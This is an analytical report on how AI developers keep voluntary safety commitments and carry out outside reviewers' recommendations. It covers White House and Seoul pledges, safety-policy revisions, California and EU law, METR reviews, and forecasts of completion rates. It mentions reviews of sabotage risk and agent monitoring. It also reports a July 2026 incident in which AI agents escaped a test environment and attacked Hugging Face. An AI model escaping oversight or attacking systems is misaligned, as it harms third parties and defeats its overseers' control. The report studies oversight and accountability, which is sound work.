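| Drug makers, required studies | Possible fines | The status of each study | The FDA |
| Drug makers, written commitments | No fine for missing the commitment itself | The status of each study | The FDA |

Meta and X show that follow-through depends on how secure the reviewer's position is, as well as on the size of the penalty. Meta faces no penalty from the Oversight Board, but it can't dismiss the Board after a bad report or take back the money already in the trust. The Board has kept the same recommendations on its list for years and has gradually obtained more evidence. X faced a possible fine but could replace the auditor whose recommendations it refused.

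These cases can't show how much each feature adds. The companies differ in size, industry and the difficulty of what reviewers asked them to do, and only Meta's record gives enough detail to estimate a completion rate. Many of the recommendations it received concern rules about speech, and politics may affect those decisions more than it would affect a decision about security logging.

Some findings about government agencies also seem to apply to private companies. Like the agencies, Meta finishes easy changes first and sometimes closes a recommendation after doing less than the reviewer asked. A forecaster can reasonably discount a private company's own reports of completion as much as a government agency's, while expecting proof to be harder to get. But the agencies' high agreement rates are a poor guide to how often companies will agree, and a company's statement that it is "exploring"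 a recommendation should not count as acceptance.

X avoided a second look at the same finding by replacing its reviewer, but an AI developer that hires an outsider for a single review can avoid one without replacing anyone.

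## How AI developers have kept voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Another nine had signed by July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the results.

Outside researchers and advocacy groups have since checked whether the companies kept these promises and later ones about elections and safety policies. They mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

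### The White House commitments

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find flaws), share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report problems, label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can run the model.

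Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators, which cover cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

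| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The published average in the study by Wang and colleagues is 52 percent. Other versions of the study give 53 or 54 percent, but the scores in the table add up to 252 out of 480 points, or 52.5 percent.

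The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 39 percent. Membership may not explain the difference, because the six include the largest developers, which publish more about their models, and some of the other ten hardly develop models at all.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, which leaves one each for Amazon and Google:

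(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 = 17 percent

Rewards for outsiders who report problems came next, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

### Why the score is not a completion rate

The score is the share of indicators for which companies published evidence, so it can overstate or understate how many of their promises they kept.

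It is too low if companies did things they never wrote about. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked Amazon what it had done about each commitment. Schrantz (2025) replied for the company that it always encrypts customers' data, but did not mention model weights. That doesn't mean Amazon leaves them unprotected. If all 16 companies had in fact done everything the weights commitment asks, they would deserve 40 more points, and the average would be:

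(252 + 40) ÷ 480 = 61 percent

The score is too high where points came easily. Eight of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, yet all eight received full marks on the four indicators for labeling such content. Leaving those cases out gives:

(252 − 32) ÷ (480 − 32) = 220 ÷ 448 = 49 percent

A company could also earn points for a weak version of what it had promised. A year after the first promises, the Transformer news article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have changed the program by the end of 2024, or the two reviews may have used different standards. OpenAI also earned the point for internal red-teaming, although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company squeezed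 its tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week.

The researchers judged compliance more strictly than some of the companies did. Salesforce said it met the commitment on outside reports because it runs a reward program. The researchers gave it no point, since it did not say that the program covers its AI systems.

A company can also earn a point even if the promise didn't change what it did. All 16 companies earned one for describing what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

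The timing, at least, suits a forecast for 12 to 24 months. The first seven companies had 17 months to carry out their commitments before evidence collection ended, and the next eight had 15. Apple, which signed last, had five, which may explain part of its low score.

### Promises about elections

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich with eight commitments on deceptive AI-made content in elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what they had reported a year later. The companies could report by answering a letter from a US senator, providing an update for the accord's website, or responding to a request from the Brennan Center. About 85 percent gave the senator some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two channels.

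Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66 percent of the commitments. A commitment counted as addressed if a company described some effort to meet it, and the reviewers took every description as true. They gave the lowest rating to any commitment on which a company reported nothing. In 65.5 percent of those cases, the company had not filed a report, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

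Google's rating on its commitment to educate the public depended on how much detail it reported. Reviewers rated the commitment as partly met based on Google's update for the website, which mentioned support for media literacy in general terms. They rated it as met based on Google's letter to the senator, which listed specific projects, including €25 million for media literacy. A forecaster can use the 66 percent as a reporting rate but not as evidence of how many promises the companies kept.

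### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came closer to an agreed recommendation, because they specified a document and a deadline. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on May 21, during the summit. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how it measures severe risks from its most advanced models. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

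The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of the promise by the deadline. The other six (38 percent) had, though the group considered even their thresholds vague. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-minus, and gave six companies an F.

More companies had published something by December 2025. The table sorts all 20 signatories using *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

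| What the company had published | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original 16 companies (63 percent) had a framework by then. Companies finishing late explain only part of the rise from 38 percent, because METR checked just whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project also checked its contents.

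Two of the companies without a published framework still lacked one in mid-2026, two years after they signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has no published framework, and it urges Mistral to publish a full one. The rate after 24 months would be 63 percent (10 of 16) if none of IBM, Samsung, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute published a framework in the first half of 2026, and 88 percent (14 of 16) if all four did.

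The lower figure is more likely, since a company that is ten months past a public deadline is in no hurry to meet it. Publishing a document is also one of the easiest promises to keep, so companies probably keep a smaller share of their promises to change how they work.

A published framework may also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found that their wording is often too vague to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent.

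### Promises rewritten before they fall due

A company can avoid breaking a voluntary commitment by rewriting or withdrawing it before it requires any action. This has no good equivalent in audit records, because an agency can't edit the auditor's recommendation.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents), companies may change their approaches over time but should explain the changes publicly.

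#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* dates most of its versions:

| Version | Date | Months until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | 13 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | 5 |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | 2 |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | 9 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | 2 |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Less than 1 |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | 1 |
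| 3.3 | May 2026 | Since replaced by 3.4 |

Only the first version of Anthropic's policy lasted a year, and the median of the seven intervals between versions is two months. Many revisions may be small, and a promise can stay the same through several of them. But anyone forecasting what Anthropic will have done in 12 months should expect a new version of the policy by then.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's review describes version 3.0 as a "walk-back" of that commitment. According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their limits.

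Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A serious argument for this is that if one careful developer stops, others will still build the dangerous models, and the careful developer will have less influence over them. The institute's seven expert reviewers were not persuaded. They called the changes a "moving goalpost" and wrote that these had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

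The disagreement is about what the original pledge was for. A promise to pause is easy to keep while a company's models are safe or its rivals are far behind. It matters only when pausing would be hard, which is when competitors are most likely to be pressing ahead. A pledge with an exception for competition may therefore never apply. But a company that expects to break an unconditional pledge under pressure is at least more honest if it says so beforehand.

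In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. According to the institute, they would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide, so a reviewer would have no action to look for after 12 or 24 months.

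#### Military use

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, but between 2024 and 2026 all four dropped those bans and sought defense work. Anthropic kept some limits, and gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. A reviewer who compared each company's conduct only with its current policy would not count the change as a breach.

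#### How to count a withdrawn promise

Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one and deletes three from its policy. It has kept 60 percent of the promises it first made, but 86 percent (six of seven) of those in its current policy.

Forecasts should use the second figure, because someone who relies on a promise today can't know whether the company will delete it. A reviewer should save the text on the day of the promise and judge the company by that copy. Some changes deserve an exception, since a developer's early thresholds may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But if the company decides this without an auditor's agreement, the change should count as a miss unless the new version serves the same purpose at least as well.

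Conditional promises need to be counted separately. A company that promised to pause above a certain level of risk, and never reached that level, has neither kept nor broken that promise. Counting such promises as kept would raise the compliance rate of companies that set very high thresholds.

### Promises that have become legal duties

California and the EU now legally require some of what companies promised in Washington and Seoul. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's.

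#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company secures unreleased model weights, which was the commitment companies did worst on in the White House study. According to the National Law Review, a developer must review its framework at least once a year, update it within 30 days of any material change, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

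Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists breaches of the framework requirements among the violations. False statements about compliance can also bring a penalty. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act (McGuireWoods (2025)).

The developer still decides what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A company that weakens its framework then has less to comply with, but the law adds a public record of the change and a penalty for ignoring the version in force at the time.

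From 2027, the state will publish summaries of the incident reports, but only in anonymous, combined form, so outsiders will not be able to use them to check a particular company.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and a developer can't remove them by editing its own policy. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the same duties another way.

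The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 percent would be €300 million, far more than California could collect for a single violation.

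#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. It asked providers of the riskiest models additional questions. No fines were publicly known by early December. Large cases may take a while, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

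California acted faster, but not under SB 53. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. This may be partly because the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

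California's attorney general opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The case could still involve SB 53, because an unfair competition claim in California can rest on a breach of another law.

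Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the older statute. The groups are seeking a court order, not damages.

Both cases are at an early stage. In the state's case, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court finds that assurance misleading, developers could face penalties for breaking public promises that no safety law required them to make.

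## What AI developers have done with outside reviewers' findings

Only one known published review of an AI developer counts both its recommendations and how many the developer carried out. In that review, METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and judged that the company had carried out eight. Most other published reviews assess a model or a company's argument and leave the company to decide what to change.

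### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can retrain such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and OpenAI can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained copies the way an attacker might and concluded that they did not reach the "High" level in its safety framework for biology or cyberattacks (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

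OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticize its method. It wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, either for better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities or for extra tests. METR classed six of its 17 recommendations as high-urgency. The totals below are based on METR's own grades.

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency, implemented | All, implemented |
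|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 (83%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

One of METR's urgent requests was for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the assessment of a new model could depend on ProtocolQA. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran the test on all the models.

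OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, one more than METR did. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR graded as only partly addressed. OpenAI had explained that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI answered that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

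METR may have been generous in counting another request as implemented. It had asked for graphs showing how results on both the biology and the cyber tests change as the model gets more computing effort. METR found graphs for only one test in OpenAI's paper, but OpenAI wrote that it had added them for both subjects. If METR's description is right, a strict count is seven of 17 requests implemented, or 41 percent.

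None of these percentages measures how often accepted recommendations were carried out. OpenAI's public reply listed changes it had already made, so it reported acceptance and completion together. Dividing METR's count by OpenAI's gives 89 percent (8 ÷ 9). This figure is a check on self-reporting, and it is well above the 58 percent in the first six Australian audits. But with nine claims, one different grade would change it by 11 points.

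The work was also unusually easy to finish, because most of it was a single round of tests and edits to a paper, with a product release as the deadline. A permanent log of changes to safety settings is harder, because it has to keep working after the reviewer leaves.

Less has been published about the recommendations that developers refused. OpenAI says it did not adopt eight of METR's recommendations, and METR reports that the company gave it reasons. The model card covers recommendations from all the outside reviewers but lists only three as not adopted. OpenAI may have merged several into one. Either way, a reader can't match the card's 13 items to METR's 17 recommendations.

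### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models is low, and METR reviews some of them. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from models acting against human wishes to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with METR's review and an internal review.

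In early 2026, METR reviewed a February 11 version of a similar report on the Claude Opus 4.6 model and a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but thought more analysis could improve it in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR (2026) expected the public version to follow the revised text.

METR's next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of 16 staff, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR reached that conclusion in an updated version that took Anthropic's planned changes into account, so Anthropic could make all of them without resolving the main criticism.

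METR (2026) also promised a further review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinions. This is a modest form of follow-up, because it would catch an unexpected change but doesn't commit METR to report whether Anthropic made the expected ones.

#### The threshold for faster research

The clearest example of a finding and the response to it concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's policy sets a warning threshold. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of its models' rate of improvement, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

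In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

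In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

That same week, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic was already past it.

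Anthropic's stated position therefore moved toward METR's within days, but METR's finding may not have been the cause. A company selling shares has its own legal reasons to disclose risks, and Anthropic relied on expected progress, whereas METR's finding was about models that existed in July. METR's main finding also included no action for Anthropic to take, so no one could mark it complete.

### The cases side by side

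Some reviews require no response. In November 2025, for example, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond earlier models. Other reviews test a company's defenses. METR's list of updates includes a March 2026 test that found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since described wider coverage.

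A blank cell in the table means no public statement is known, though the company may still have acted. The entries for METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are based on the summaries of those reviews, so the full reviews may contain more suggestions.

| Review | Finding | Explicit recommendation | Written acceptance | Promised date | Action reported | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
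| October 2025: METR on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | The tests could be stronger | 17 | 9, listed after the work | | 9 adopted | 8 implemented |
| November 2025: METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Low-risk step | | | | | |
| March 2026: METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | Mostly clear, but more analysis would help in places | | | | Revised text sent to METR | METR reviewed the revised text |
| March 2026: METR on Anthropic's monitoring | Weaknesses | | | | | |
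| May 2026: METR on Anthropic's February risk report | Conclusion not adequately supported | | | | Changes planned | METR reviewed the planned changes |
| October 2026: METR on OpenAI's monitoring | Gaps | | | | Wider coverage | |
| November 2026: METR on Anthropic's August risk report | Low risk, but threshold plausibly crossed | | | | Threshold declared met | |

The column for promised dates is empty, so a forecaster can't tell slow work from abandoned work. One organization wrote all seven reviews in the table, and they concern just two developers.

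### Who may publish, redact or delay

Until late 2026, METR generally needed a developer's permission to publish. OpenAI had to approve the gpt-oss summary and asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR did so and reports that the change did not affect its conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text (METR (2026)).

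Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which came out on October 20. The review reports that the company redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes. But a veto matters most for reviews that are never published, and outsiders can't count those.

Both companies have since announced better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors.

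| Question | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How much access? | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes? | METR, with no company veto | Each assessor |
| What can the company redact? | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information |
| Can the company delay publication? | Unclear | It can ask for a delay |
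| Must anyone track accepted findings to closure? | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

A developer's power to redact can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from about eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR took no payment for it, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

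METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That may be enough for a forecast of verified completion, because an agreed action would count if METR confirmed that Anthropic had finished it, even if the proof stayed secret. The public would be relying on METR's judgment, much as it relies on GAO's.

#### Altman's pledge

OpenAI's program is also an early test of a voluntary commitment. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Two months later, the pilot program appeared much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

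*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. The program may satisfy a weaker promise that companies made in a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge. Someone scoring OpenAI would therefore record a success or a partial failure depending on which promise they scored it against. OpenAI could still widen access after the pilot.

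#### What happens after the assessors leave

OpenAI's published protocols have headings for scope, workspace security, dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. None is for follow-up, although one of the sections could cover it. Anthropic's announcement focuses on access and publishing the results of risk assessments.

This is more important because the visits are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how the company tests its models for deception and similar behavior. If both visits began when the assessors announced them in mid-November 2026, Transluce would finish around the end of December and Apollo in mid-March 2027. Neither team would still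 be there 12 months after OpenAI accepted a finding, so the assessors would have to return or hand the list to another reviewer.

Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It could use that right to tell readers whether it was able to check earlier findings.

### Why these cases don't yield a rate

Reviewers have made few explicit recommendations in public. Of the seven reviews in the table, only the one of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests gives the number of recommendations. METR's verdict that a report "does not adequately support" its conclusion is a serious criticism, but Anthropic could respond with new evidence, a weaker conclusion or a different argument, and observers could disagree about whether it had done enough.

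Companies can also act on a finding that contains no recommendation, and a tally of completed recommendations would not include that work. SecureBio compared gpt-oss-120b with the strongest openly available model it knew of, but newer open models came out soon afterward. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss-120b with those models itself and published the result.

The 17 recommendations to OpenAI are too few to establish a reliable rate for AI developers in general. Even if they were a random sample of reviewers' recommendations to AI developers, a 95 percent confidence interval around eight out of 17 would run from 26 to 69 percent. They came from one reviewer on one project, so the real uncertainty is larger.

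Published cases are also a selected group, because developers choose whom to invite and, until recently, could usually stop publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gave private reports to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. A public count would miss any recommendations in those private reports. It could make companies' record look better than it is if they hide findings they have ignored, or worse if they fix sensitive problems without announcing it.

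Nobody keeps a public register of reviewers' findings at AI developers, the developers' replies and what happened next. A register could protect confidentiality by leaving out technical details. Colorado's auditors keep the details of some security weaknesses secret but publish each one's deadline and status. An AI register could list each finding's reference number, acceptance date, due date, current status and the name of whoever checked it.

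Producing an implementation rate would take time. If a register covered every recommendation that developers accepted during 2027, the last of them would be 12 months old at the end of 2028 and 24 months old at the end of 2029.

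## An estimate for AI developers

Nobody has published a forecast of how often AI developers will carry out the recommendations they accept. The estimates below are original, based on government records and adjusted for what is known about companies. When a developer accepts a recommendation to change a procedure, the estimated chance of verified completion is 35 percent within 12 months and 45 percent within 24, provided that a reviewer with access comes back to check.

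### The starting rate

The Australian follow-up audits are the best starting point, because they cover only recommendations that organizations agreed to, and auditors checked the work themselves. GAO's record is larger, but it includes refused recommendations and has no rate at 24 months.

Across the seven Australian audits, agencies fully carried out an average of 49 percent of recommendations. This average gives each audit equal weight, so it suits a forecast about one organization better than the pooled figure of 51 percent. Auditors often checked later than 24 months, so 49 percent could be too high for a 24-month estimate. But agencies' own 24-month reports also gave 49 percent after a discount for false claims.

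Other overseers' records give little reason to change that number. An estimated 53 percent of accepted GAO recommendations had been carried out after 24 months, and the NTSB probably closes fewer than half of its recommendations acceptably in that time. Queensland's public bodies rated 43 percent of eight years of audit recommendations as fully implemented and 52 percent as partly implemented, according to the Queensland Parliament.

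The rates are also similar when partly implemented recommendations are included. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about Australian federal agencies, found that agencies had at least partly implemented 67 of 73 accepted recommendations, or 92 percent. The comparable share in the seven audits is 90 percent (145 of 161), excluding work still under way.

Companies call for a modest reduction. Meta's upper limit was 35 percent on the strict count. Giving that figure a quarter of the weight:

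0.75 × 49 + 0.25 × 35 = 45.5 percent, or about 45

The weight is a judgement, and it is low because Meta is only one company. OpenAI's work on METR's 17 recommendations gets no weight because OpenAI had asked only for quick tasks.

### How far one developer may be from the average

An average of 45 percent says little about a particular developer if developers differ a lot. The Australian rates ran from 26 to 100 percent. A beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value of an unknown rate is, can turn that spread into a measure of uncertainty. The curve depends on the mean of the observed rates, m, and on a number called the concentration, k, which comes from the mean and the variance, v:

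k = m × (1 − m) ÷ v − 1 = 0.490 × 0.510 ÷ 0.068 − 1 = 2.7

Some of the variance is due to chance, because each audit checked only 18 to 33 recommendations. Subtracting the variance expected from chance raises k to 3.2, so 3 is a reasonable round figure.

The concentration works like a number of cases already seen. With k at 3, three checked outcomes from a developer count for as much as the whole base rate. The updated forecast is:

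(k × m + findings completed) ÷ (k + findings checked)

Suppose a reviewer has checked five of a developer's accepted findings and confirmed four as complete. Starting from 45 percent, the forecast for the next finding is:

(3 × 0.45 + 4) ÷ (3 + 5) = 5.35 ÷ 8 = 67 percent

Starting from the unadjusted Australian mean gives an estimate of 68 percent. Before the check, there was an 80 percent chance that the developer's own rate lay between about 12 and 80 percent. Afterward, the 80 percent range is about 45 to 85 percent, so the rate is still very uncertain even after five good observations.

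The value of k is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem, because it depends heavily on the one Australian audit with a perfect score. GAO's five-year rates for individual agencies vary far less. Legis1 puts the Energy Department's rate at 73 percent, which falls among the four agency rates given earlier. The table applies the same formula to other sets of rates.

| Where the spread comes from | k | Forecast after four of five |
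|---|---|---|
| Seven Australian audits | 3 | 67% |
| White House scores of 16 AI companies | 5 | 63% |
| Australian audits without the perfect score | 10 | 57% |
| GAO rates for five agencies | 20 | 52% |

A low k seems right for AI developers. Wang and colleagues' White House scores measure published evidence rather than completion, but they suggest that AI companies differ from one another almost as much as the Australian agencies did. Federal departments are probably more alike because they share budget rules, a legislature and an auditor.

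#### Why a developer's own count needs a discount

The update works only with verified outcomes. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. As of October 19, 2026, *Previous goals*, an archive on the company's website, listed four of the goals as completed and one as retired.

That happens to be four out of five, but Anthropic chose the goals and graded itself. If each claim of completion has the 58 percent chance of being fully true found in the first six Australian audits, the expected number of real completions is 4 × 0.58, or 2.3. The forecast would then be:

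(3 × 0.45 + 2.3) ÷ 8 = 46 percent

A developer's favorable report on itself therefore barely changes the starting rate. Discounting self-reports this way may be unfair to Anthropic, which publishes each goal's original wording beside its own account of what it did.

### Adjusting for the type of action

No one has measured completion rates at AI developers by type of action, so the adjustments here are mostly judgement, guided by individual cases.

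Requests to publish or correct a document are the easiest to carry out. Anthropic finished an internal report on data retention three days before its deadline, and considered a set of policy proposals complete about a week after their deadline. In May 2026 METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, an error someone could correct in minutes. Requests for a plan are harder, because people then have to follow it. In Queensland, recommendations about strategic and operational planning were the least often implemented.

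The starting rate needs no adjustment for recommendations that ask for changes in procedure, because many of the Australian recommendations did the same. The main danger is that the developer starts a routine and then drops it. Anthropic's retired goal included regular checks of whether a sample of its training data conflicted with Claude's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave. Anthropic ran the checks, concluded that they found nothing its other reviews had missed, and stopped running them routinely. That may have been a sensible use of staff time, but if an outside reviewer had recommended a standing check, the recommendation would count as incomplete.

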